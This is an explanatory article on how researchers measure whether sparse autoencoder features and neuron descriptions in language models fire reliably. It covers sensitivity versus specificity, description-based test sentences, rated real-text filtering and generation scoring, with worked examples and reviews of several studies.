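# Measuring how reliably sparse autoencoder features fire, using test texts written by language models

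## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what its activating examples leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can name. One feature may respond to text in Arabic script, another to requests for harmful information. Researchers use features to find out what a model has learned, steer its output and trace its computations. Almost all of this work starts from a judgement about what a feature responds to, which people usually make by reading passages on which the feature fires.

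Reading the passages where a feature fires cannot show how often it fails to fire on other relevant passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a feature for harmful requests. Ideally, it would fire on all of them, but it might fire on only a small, arbitrary subset.

### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Individual neurons are poor units of study because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition,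 in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. On this account, the model can tolerate overlap between directions because few concepts are present at once. If that is right, an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to find that set.

An SAE attempts this in two steps. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of open SAEs from Google DeepMind, the encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of length $n$ into a list of $M$ feature activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$:

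$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has one row of the encoder matrix, one bias and one column of the decoder matrix, which is the feature's direction. The encoder takes the dot product of the feature's row with $\mathbf{x}$, adds the bias, and passes the result through $\sigma$, which sets small or negative values to zero. If the output is above zero, the feature fires, and the decoder adds the feature's direction, multiplied by that output, to the reconstruction.

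A feature fires on a token when its value before $\sigma$ is applied exceeds a threshold, which depends on the choice of $\sigma$. With the older ReLU function, the threshold is zero. The JumpReLU function in Gemma Scope has a separate positive threshold for each feature, learned in training. The TopK function keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A TopK feature can therefore fail to fire on a text only because $k$ other features had larger values.

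No labels enter the training. The SAE adjusts its weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the features that fired, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. (Many SAEs penalise the sum of the activations, the L1 norm, because a raw count is awkward to optimise.) Raising $\lambda$ makes fewer features fire per token but worsens the reconstruction. An SAE's width is its number of features, $M$, and its L0 is the average number of features that fire per token. Widths in Gemma Scope run from about 16,000 to about a million. One of its million-feature SAEs, for the small Google model Gemma 2 2B, has an L0 of 107, so on average about one feature in ten thousand fires on each token.

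A good score on this trade-off means little by itself. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with only one feature firing per token could reconstruct everything perfectly, by having a direction for every possible vector, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Training for sparsity can also cause misses, because it rewards an SAE for leaving a feature off wherever other features can fill in for it. One known result is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific feature fires in its place.

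### Why nobody can check the features against the right answer

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so researchers cannot test an SAE by comparing its features with those concepts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, gives this as the reason researchers train SAEs to optimize proxies such as sparsity and reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues say that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

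Researchers do have a list of the true directions when they build the data themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, all with the correct width and L0. When some directions were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The TopK SAE recovered 43%, and in an easier setting with equally frequent directions it recovered 99.9%, so the failure is not inherent to the method. Random directions may also be a poor model of what a language model learns. Still, the results show that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding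 most of the directions that produced it.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a larger artificial test bed in which features correlate and form hierarchies. Because the true firings are recorded, researchers can count misses directly, which they can't do for a real language model, where no such record exists.

Unlike a neuron, which is part of the model, an SAE feature is a learned approximation to something in the model, as Tian and colleagues stress. Suppose a "neuroscience" feature stays off during a passage about neurons and axons. The SAE may have learned a poor detector for neuroscience. Or the feature may accurately track something narrower, such as academic writing about the mind, and have been given the wrong name. Without the list of concepts, we can't directly tell which explanation is right.

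### How features get their descriptions and scores

A single SAE can have millions of features (the largest that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million). That is too many for people to interpret, so language models do most of the interpreting. The procedure goes back to 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues described a version for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran 10 million tokens of text through the language model and its SAE and recorded where each feature fired. They then showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 activating examples for each feature and asked for a short description of the common pattern. Each example was 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked.

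A second prompt then tests the description. In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, a language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature fires at each token of some text, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In detection, the model judges only whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage, while in fuzzing it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones where the feature fires. The auto-interpretability score in SAEBench is a form of detection. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the judge model writes its description from 15 windows of 21 tokens each, then picks out which of 14 new windows make the feature fire, and the score is the share it gets right.

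The choice of examples shapes the description. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest activating examples lead to narrow descriptions that fit those examples but fail on weaker firings, while examples from the whole range of strengths can lead to descriptions too broad to mean much. A more basic problem is that even partly random SAEs can score well. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding either the feature directions or the firing patterns at or near random values. The best of these scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. They ran that comparison only once, and the directions in the strongest baseline could still drift some way from their random start. Still, the result suggests that a feature can have a readable firing pattern without revealing much about the model.

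### Sensitivity and specificity

Two conditional probabilities separate what activating examples reveal from what they hide. Turner, Jermyn and Batson, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), define them for a feature and a concept as follows:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature fires})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{concept present})$$

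An invented example shows how much they can differ. A corpus has 10,000 passages, 100 of them about neuroscience. A feature fires on 42 of the 10,000 passages, meaning that its activation is above zero on at least one token in each.

| | About neuroscience | About something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Feature does not fire | 60 | 9,898 | 9,958 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

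Anyone who reads the activating examples sees only the top row, where 40 of the 42 passages are about neuroscience. That is a specificity of 0.95, so the feature looks almost perfect. But its sensitivity is 0.40, because it fires on only 40 of the 100 neuroscience passages. The 60 it misses are in the second row, among nearly ten thousand passages that nobody has a reason to read.

The two quantities are tied together by Bayes' rule:

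$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{specificity} \times \frac{P(\text{feature fires})}{P(\text{concept present})}$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.952 × 0.0042 / 0.01 = 0.40. Reading activating examples gives the specificity, and a computer can count how often the feature fires. The concept's frequency in the corpus is harder to measure, because somebody has to judge texts on which the feature did not fire. The alternative is to obtain texts that already contain the concept, for instance by having a language model write them.

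The auto-interpretability score doesn't fill this gap either. All its positive cases are passages on which the feature fired, and the rest are mostly random text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses simple arithmetic to show why this matters for the score of Bills and colleagues, which it describes as resting on ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. By the same arithmetic, misses make up 0.6% of the passages in the invented corpus, so five random passages would include at least one miss only about 3% of the time. Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples, but even 100 random silent passages from the invented corpus would contain only 0.6 misses on average. If one did turn up, the judge would expect the feature to fire and the description would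 lose one mark out of 200 when it didn't, so the feature's most serious fault would be recorded as a small error in its description.

Sensitivity is easy to check for some features. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, defines exactly. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, and 98% for strong activations, so the feature had good specificity. However, in a handful of random examples, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. The researchers said that they focused more on specificity because they worried most about features that respond to several unrelated things, as neurons do. They also said that they chose features like this one because they were easy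 to analyse, and that it would be hard to write a simple computational definition for most others, such as one for text about fantasy games.

### The same quantities under other names

Papers on this subject use some terms in conflicting ways, which can reverse the meaning of a result. Statisticians define "specificity" as the share of irrelevant passages on which a detector stays off. In the invented corpus that would be 9,898 out of 9,900, but this is not very informative, because a feature that rarely fires will score close to 1 anyway. SAE researchers use "specificity" to mean what statisticians call precision.

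A second source of confusion is whether researchers are grading the feature or its description. Huang and colleagues grade the description as a prediction of when a neuron fires. Its "precision" is the share of texts fitting the description that make the neuron fire, which is the neuron's sensitivity to the described concept. Its "recall" is the share of texts making the neuron fire that fit the description, which is the neuron's specificity. Gao and colleagues grade descriptions the same way, and Paulo and colleagues use a description's "sensitivity" to mean how many of the feature's firings it accounts for.

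| Quantity | Value in the example | Name when the feature is graded | Name when the description is graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant texts on which the feature fires | 40/100 | Sensitivity (Anthropic, Tian and colleagues); recall in statistics | Precision (Huang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues) |
| Share of firing texts that are relevant | 40/42 | Specificity (Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic); precision in statistics | Recall (Huang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues); sensitivity (Paulo and colleagues) |
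| Share of irrelevant texts on which the feature stays off | 9,898/9,900 | Specificity in statistics | No common name |

The two ways of grading can attribute the same errors to either the description or the unit. Gao and colleagues discuss an example from Bills and colleagues, a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" would score highly because the word is there every time the unit fires, but they consider it a bad description because it is too broad and so has low precision. Someone who took "stop" as the concept would report the same numbers as poor sensitivity in the unit, while someone who took "don't stop" or "can't stop" as the concept might find no fault with the unit.

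## Sentences written from a neuron's description (Huang and others, 2023)

A neuron's activating examples do not include the texts it misses, but a researcher can use the neuron's description to produce some. If GPT-4 has described a neuron as firing on colour words, another language model can write sentences containing colour words, and the researcher can count how many make the neuron fire. Huang and colleagues did this for neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. They picked neurons whose descriptions had already scored high on an older test, so the failures they found are more surprising.

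### How the descriptions got their scores

The descriptions came from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which covered 307,200 neurons. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts that contained the neuron's highest activations, formatted as a list of tokens with their activations. GPT-4 then wrote a short description.

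They scored the description by simulation, with GPT-4 as the simulator. The score is the correlation between its predictions $p_i$ and the real activations $a_i$ over $n$ tokens of unseen text:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \mu_a)(p_i - \mu_p)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_p}$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations.

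Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, explain that most neurons fire too rarely for a random sample of text to show much of their behaviour. The OpenAI team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the neuron's strongest activating excerpts with random ones. In a more demanding test, they replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured the change in the model's output, but this took too much compute to run widely.

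Most descriptions scored badly. In its summary of the work, published under the same title, OpenAI reports more than 1,000 neurons with descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which it says means they account for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". OpenAI also warns that a high-scoring description could do very poorly on text unlike the text used for scoring. The team had already used some generated text. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to a description, then revised the description based on how the neuron responded to them.

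Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) had also graded descriptions with generated sentences before Huang and colleagues did. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, they had GPT-3 write 20 sentences for each candidate description, half of them related to it and half not. Their score is the difference between the unit's average responses to the two halves, in standard deviations. They tested the method on 54 artificial units with known descriptions and recovered the right one 88% of the time. But an average can hide misses. A unit that responds with a 4 to half of the related sentences and a 0 to the rest gets the same score as one that responds with a 2 to all of them.

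### A description as a set of strings

Counting misses requires deciding which texts a description covers. Huang and colleagues treat the meaning of a description $E$ as a set of strings, written $[\![E]\!]$. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and also "the year before 2002" and other ways of referring to the same years. The set is infinite, so they test a finite part of it.

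They then read the description as a claim about a neuron $a$. For every string $q$ in the test set $Q$,

$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!]$$

In words, the neuron fires on all of the strings that fit the description and only on those. (If a string has several tokens, the highest activation counts.) The claim can fail in two ways. If the neuron stays silent on "2001", that is a miss, which the paper calls a Type I error. If it fires on "pizza", that is a Type II error. The two scores are:

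$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in [\![E]\!],\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in [\![E]\!]\}|}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in [\![E]\!],\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|}$$

Precision here is the neuron's sensitivity to the described concept, and recall is its specificity. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low.

### The two test sets

The study took a random sample of 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8. That larger group was the top 0.6% of the neurons GPT-4 had described.

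One test set for each neuron was designed to find misses. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or short phrases that fit the neuron's description, then wrote a sentence around each one. The model was instructed to mark the word with asterisks and to avoid starting the sentence with it, presumably because GPT-2 XL reads from left to right and would have no context for a first word. The paper prints a sample for the description "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking". The list runs from "grateful" to "forgive" and contains "crucial" twice. Three of the 20 sentences start with their target word despite the instruction, but none of these slips makes a sentence irrelevant to the description.

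The other test set was meant to find firings that the description doesn't predict. A generator can't target these, because a description of colour words doesn't mention that the neuron also fires on, say, place names. So Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the description. In their sample prompt, GPT-3.5 gets 20 words, including "phoenix", "grandchildren" and "silver", and picks out the five colours.

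The researchers checked the data by hand and found over 95% of the sentences valid. Most of the mistakes involved descriptions about the form of a word, such as its spelling. GPT-3.5 receives text as tokens rather than letters, so it can easily list a word that lacks the right letters. The researchers used a short program to check spelling. Other errors came from vague descriptions, which a string could fit on one reading but not on another. The researchers removed the wrong and ambiguous sentences from the test sets.

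Huang and others don't report how many sentences they read, or whether they knew which ones had made the neuron fire. Still, invalid sentences can't account for much of the result. Even if 5% of the test sentences were invalid and none of them made the neuron fire, removing them would only raise a precision of 0.64 to about 0.67.

### What the 300 neurons did

Precision was in fact 0.64 on average, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. So a typical neuron stayed silent on more than a third of the sentences written to fit its description, and half of the strings that did make it fire did not fit. When the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons instead, F1 was 0.00, so the descriptions do carry real information. Some of the misses are hard to predict from the description:

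| Description | The neuron fires in | The neuron stays silent in |
|---|---|---|
| The word "most" and words related to comparison | "a singular event for most people" | "the most talented artist" |
| Reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" |
| Years, specifically four-digit years | "took power in Cuba in 1959" | "re-entry in 2003" |

Descriptions about the form of a word did better, with a precision of 0.78 against 0.62 for the rest.

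These figures give equal weight to every string that GPT-3.5 listed, whether it is common or rare in real text. A neuron that fires on the common members of a category and misses the rare ones would score better on a sample of ordinary prose. The recall figure is also slightly unfair to Bills and colleagues, because it counts every firing above zero, while a high simulation score was only supposed to mean that the description captured the strongest firings.

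Most of the unpredicted firings were on strings that were unrelated to the description but had something in common with each other, as one would expect if a single neuron represents several concepts. A few were on strings that meant the opposite of the description. For example, GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy, and the neuron's activations had much the same distribution on both kinds of sentence.

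The misses may be less serious if several neurons share a concept and some fire when others don't. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the combined activations of the neurons with the most similar descriptions. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with sixteen. But sixteen randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so using the descriptions to choose them added only 0.04.

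The simulation score did not predict a description's F1 (the correlation was about −0.1). However, all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. The result shows that the score can't rank descriptions within that range, but not whether a description that scores 0.9 is better than one that scores 0.2.

### How a description can score perfectly and be half wrong

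Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with a made-up neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If GPT-3.5 writes test sentences from this description, about half of them will contain "2001". The neuron won't fire on those, so precision will be about 0.50.

Of the ten excerpts behind the simulation score, the top five all contain "2000", because nothing else makes the neuron fire. The simulator predicts a firing on "2000" and is right each time. It would be wrong only on "2001", which can appear only in the random five. If a fraction $r$ of the corpus excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

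$$1 - (1 - r)^5 \approx 5r$$

With $r$ at 0.1%, that is about 0.5%, so the description can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. It would take nearly 700 random excerpts to have an even chance of finding a "2001".

Finding one would not help much anyway. Suppose that each excerpt has 64 tokens, that "2000" appears once in each of the top five, that one random excerpt contains "2001", and that activations and predictions are all either 0 or 1. The simulator is then wrong on one token out of 640, and the correlation falls to 0.91, which is still above the 0.8 threshold that Huang and colleagues used to select their neurons.

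A later experiment supports this argument on real units. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, took the correct concept labels for units in vision and language models and added random false labels until the concept covered twice as many inputs. This is a general form of the "2000 and 2001" mistake, and a good score should fall in response. Correlation over the whole dataset fell for 99.9% of units on average, but correlation with top-and-random sampling fell for only 60%. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why descriptions with high simulation scores had low F1 scores.

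Oikarinen and colleagues also found the opposite weakness in tests that rely on generated inputs alone. If a neuron fires on all pets but its description is "dog", every generated sentence about a dog makes it fire, so precision is 1 and the test doesn't detect that the neuron also fires on cats. Narrowing a description can therefore raise its sensitivity. When they removed half of the correct labels at random, precision fell for only 46% of units. F1 passed both of their tests, because its recall component penalises a description that is too narrow. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the strings from the corpus make it possible to calculate recall.

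### Why a miss counts against the description

Huang and colleagues count every miss as an error in the description, not in the neuron. This is reasonable because a neuron is part of the model. GPT-2 XL computes with whatever value the neuron takes, so there is no truer version of the neuron to compare it with. Tian and colleagues write that tests of this kind "cleanly evaluate" descriptions of neurons, but not descriptions of SAE features.

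One neuron with the description "days of the week" missed days that did not follow the word "on", and it consistently fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did follow "on". The neuron seems to respond fairly consistently to certain names after "on", though it would count as a bad detector of weekdays if judged by its description. The misses were useful because they pointed towards a better description.

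Sometimes, though, precision is low because of how the generator interprets the description. One of GPT-4's descriptions is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Suppose that the neuron fires only on full stops. Precision is 1 if the generator writes only sentences ending in full stops, but one third if it writes equal numbers of sentences ending in full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. Removing ambiguous sentences helps only when somebody notices the ambiguity, and more than 30% of the descriptions in the dataset contain the phrase "related to", which can cover almost anything. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing descriptions. That would settle what counts as a miss, but only for concepts that a program can recognise.

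## Real text filtered for a concept (Anthropic, 2024)

For a few concepts, a program can find the relevant passages in real text. DNA sequences are mostly strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so researchers can model them as random draws from those letters and compute how much more likely a string is under that model than in ordinary text. No such formula exists for neuroscience, so Turner, Jermyn and Batson of Anthropic used a language model to rate how relevant a concept is to passages of ordinary text. They counted how often a feature fired on the passages with the highest ratings.

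They preferred filtering real text to having a model write the passages because sensitivity is an average over all the ways a concept comes up. Suppose that a neuroscience feature fires on 90% of popular writing about the brain but only 10% of research papers. If 30% of the neuroscience in a corpus is popular writing and the rest is papers, the feature's sensitivity is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If a model wrote the test passages and made 80% of them popular writing, the measured sensitivity would be 0.74. To avoid this error, the model would have to produce all the uses of a concept in the right proportions. A model that filters text only has to recognise the concept, because the corpus sets the proportions.

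### How the filter works

The features came from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Anthropic project that trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The paper highlighted four easily interpreted features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature against its label, and the strong activations all fit well. The researchers did not measure sensitivity, partly because they found it hard to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

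For the sensitivity test, the rating model receives a piece of text and a "potentially fuzzy concept". It first writes out its reasoning about how often the text mentions the concept and how central the concept is to the meaning, then gives a rating from 0 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the four concepts, for a total of 640,000 ratings. The researchers kept the snippets rated 9 or 10.

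Claude 3 Sonnet, the model under study, processed each snippet within a 2,048-token passage. A feature counted as firing if it was active on at least one of the snippet's 128 tokens, and as a miss otherwise. This rule is lenient, since a feature that fired at random on one token in a hundred would count as firing on 72% of snippets.

Before the main run, the researchers compared ratings from different versions of Claude on snippets where the relevant feature fired. The versions ranked the snippets similarly and seldom differed by more than two points, although Claude 3 Haiku tended to give very high or very low ratings. The researchers also checked some ratings by hand and found them reassuring. However, versions of the same model may share mistakes. Most snippets on which these features fire are relevant, so the comparison is a weak test of how often the rater mistakes irrelevant text for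 relevant text.

That kind of error matters a lot when a concept is rare. In the invented corpus from the first section, 100 of the 10,000 passages are about neuroscience. A rater that recognised all 100 but passed 1% of the other 9,900 would keep 199 passages. A feature that fired on every neuroscience passage and nothing else would appear to have a sensitivity of only 0.50. The high cut-off of 9 should reduce this problem, and the researchers spot-checked highly rated snippets where the features had not fired. But the cut-off also removes passages that only touch on a concept, so the results apply to its clearest instances.

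### What the highlighted features missed

Three of the four highlighted features did not fire on most of the snippets where their concept was present, even the snippets with the highest ratings. The researchers could not test the fourth, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the 160,000 snippets contained too little text about the bridge.

The brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about why axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, fail to grow through scar tissue. The passage names several proteins that may block them and discusses how the central nervous system develops and regenerates. Claude gave it a 10 for "neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds", which seems right.

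The label may be too broad, though, a problem that Templeton and colleagues had warned about. Many of the strongest activating examples they show for this feature come from people chatting about neuroscience, such as one who enjoys books on the subject and another who recommends a book on consciousness. The researchers describe the feature as firing on discussions of neuroscience books and courses, along with cognitive science, psychology and related philosophy. There is no reason to expect a feature for that sort of conversation to fire on a technical account of axon growth.

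A label that is too broad can make a neuron seem less reliable than it is. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a pet neuron fires on only half of the pictures that fit the label "animal". The label "neuroscience" could be too broad in the same way. Filtering again with a narrower label, such as "people discussing neuroscience books and courses", would help to check this, but it would need more text because the narrower concept is rarer.

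The label is less likely to explain the transit feature's miss, because the feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and Templeton and colleagues list tunnels among the things it responds to. The tourist attractions feature missed a passage on the history of Angkor Wat, which covers the temple's moats and an invasion in 1177. Claude rated this passage 9 but wrote in its reasoning that the text doesn't explicitly discuss tourism, so the rating may be too high.

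Anthropic's researchers also ranked all the features in each dictionary by the number of highly rated snippets on which they fired. The highlighted features came within roughly the top 0.1% to 10%. In the million-feature SAE, about a thousand features rank above one at the 0.1% mark, but a feature can reach the top of this ranking just by firing very often. The top feature for brain sciences seems to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of human subjects, whether or not they involve the brain. The researchers could not work out what the top transit feature responds to.

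Only the tourist attractions ranking produced a convincing alternative. A feature for the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet rated 9 or more, but missed some when the researchers lowered the cut-off. It may have fired on all the top-rated snippets because Claude gave its highest ratings to historical passages, like the one on Angkor Wat.

These results are preliminary and cover three hand-picked features. The researchers ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's early experiments presented at a lab meeting. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from March 2024, and its SAEs used the older ReLU activation function with an L1 penalty.

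### Several features for one concept

Other features may cover some of the text that a highlighted feature misses. On tokens where the brain sciences feature was off, the researchers found another feature that tends to fire very close to the word "brain". The two Arabic features in the first section split the text between them in a similar way. The researchers then took the 50 features that fired on the most snippets and charted which of them fired on each top-rated snippet. The snippets fell into groups with very different firing patterns, which suggests that Claude 3 Sonnet represents different kinds of text about one concept in different ways. The researchers concluded that the sensitivity of one feature does not show how well the whole SAE captures a concept.

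A natural next step is to measure the sensitivity of a group of features:

$$P(\text{at least one of } f_1, \dots, f_k \text{ fires} \mid \text{concept present})$$

Adding features to the group can only raise this number, so a high value means little unless the group is specific. Twenty unrelated features that each fired on a random 10% of snippets would together cover 88% of the snippets for any concept. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with neurons, where sixteen random ones did nearly as well as sixteen with relevant descriptions.

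This formula also does not capture concepts that features represent only in combination. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state would identify New York City when both fire, though neither is specific to the city.

If an SAE represents the model faithfully, its interpretable features should together account for every clear instance of a concept. Anthropic's researchers say they could not fully achieve this. One possible reason is that the SAE lacks features for some of the information in the model. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE.

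### The cost of finding enough examples

Real text preserves the natural mix of a concept's uses, at least in the corpus the researchers chose, but most of it is irrelevant to any given concept. This problem gets worse as SAEs get wider, because wider SAEs have features for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE with $N$ working features has about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in $N$ tokens. Their largest SAE had about 12 million working features, because many of its 34 million features never fired. A concept that appears once in 12 million tokens would turn up about twice in Anthropic's 160,000 snippets. Finding 100 mentions would take more than nine million snippets, each with its own written rating.

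Tian and colleagues have a language model write the test texts, and call their approach "more scalable and efficient" than filtering. Filtering requires rating new text for each new concept, but the same rated snippets can then test every feature in an SAE against that concept. Anthropic's researchers produced their rankings this way.

Human raters face the same difficulty. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that it would cost about $600 to have three people label a whole image dataset for one neuron and one description. A small random sample is cheaper but may contain no instance of a rare concept. They therefore picked images using the neuron's activation and a cheap image model's guess about whether the concept was present. To correct for this, they weighted each image by

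$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the image's chance of selection in a random sample and $q(x)$ is its chance under their method. Every image kept a small chance of selection, so the cheap model's mistakes could not rule any out. This reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30.

The same approach could make filtering cheaper, but a sensitivity test should choose texts mostly by the cheap model's guess. Oikarinen, Yan and others chose inputs by activation because this helps estimate the correlation between a neuron and a concept. Measuring sensitivity also requires relevant texts where the feature is off, which choosing by activation would rarely find.

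Researchers can also filter text without a label. According to Tian and colleagues, Gao and colleagues turned a feature's activating examples into short patterns of tokens with wildcards and searched a dataset for matches. This avoids the risk of a bad label, but it can only find text that shares wording with the examples. A pattern made from conversations about neuroscience books would be unlikely to match the axon passage.

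### Later uses of rated text

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for feature descriptions, uses a language model to rate real sentences as 0, 1 or 2 for a concept and discards the 1s as ambiguous. To limit the number of ratings, it starts with 500 sentences per feature, 50 with the feature's strongest activations and 450 from lower ranges. If fewer than 15 contain the concept, it draws another 500.

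The choice of sentences for the model to rate depends on the feature's own activations, so the share of relevant sentences that make the feature fire is no longer an estimate of its sensitivity. Puri and colleagues instead report "responsiveness", which depends on how often a relevant sentence activates the feature more strongly than an irrelevant one. With their own feature descriptions, the average was 0.78 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with 65,000.

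They also compared GPT-4o mini, which they used for most ratings, with the larger GPT-4o. The two models gave the same rating to 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2. Because there were twelve times as many 0s as 2s, even the 7% of 0s on which the models differed amount to about 16,000 sentences, compared with fewer than 20,000 that GPT-4o rated 2. GPT-4o mini may have rated many of those 16,000 sentences 1, which would exclude them, but any that it rated 2 would count as relevant text.

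In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use features to label large collections of documents, so misses matter more directly to them. If a feature misses half the documents about a topic, the topic will look half as common as it is. They had a language model judge real text to check whether concepts occurred together when their features did. The pairs they found generally held up better than those from other methods. This check does not measure sensitivity, because two features can each miss half of their concept and still tend to fire on the same documents.

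## Texts written from a feature's description (EleutherAI, 2024, and later scores)

A corpus may contain only a few mentions of a rare concept, but a language model can write as many as a researcher asks for. In July 2024, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit lab, used model-written texts to grade the descriptions of SAE features, much as Huang and colleagues had done for neurons. Later researchers added texts that should not make the feature fire, and one group trained a model to write descriptions that score well. The problem with all of these tests is that a feature may fail to fire on a text written from its description either because the description is wrong or because the feature is unreliable.

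### Ten texts per description

In generation scoring, a language model reads a feature's description and writes 10 texts that should make the feature fire. The researchers run the texts through the model under study and its SAE. The score is the share of texts on which the feature fires.

EleutherAI tried this on 300 descriptions from a GPT-2 SAE with about 131,000 features. For many of the descriptions, no generated text made the feature fire. The researchers suggest that the generator may have been too weak to write suitable texts, or that the description may have left out context the feature needs.

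Chance is a less likely explanation for a score of zero. Ten texts give only a rough estimate, but a feature that fires on half of such texts would score zero about 0.1% of the time, and one that fires on a fifth of them would do so about 11% of the time.

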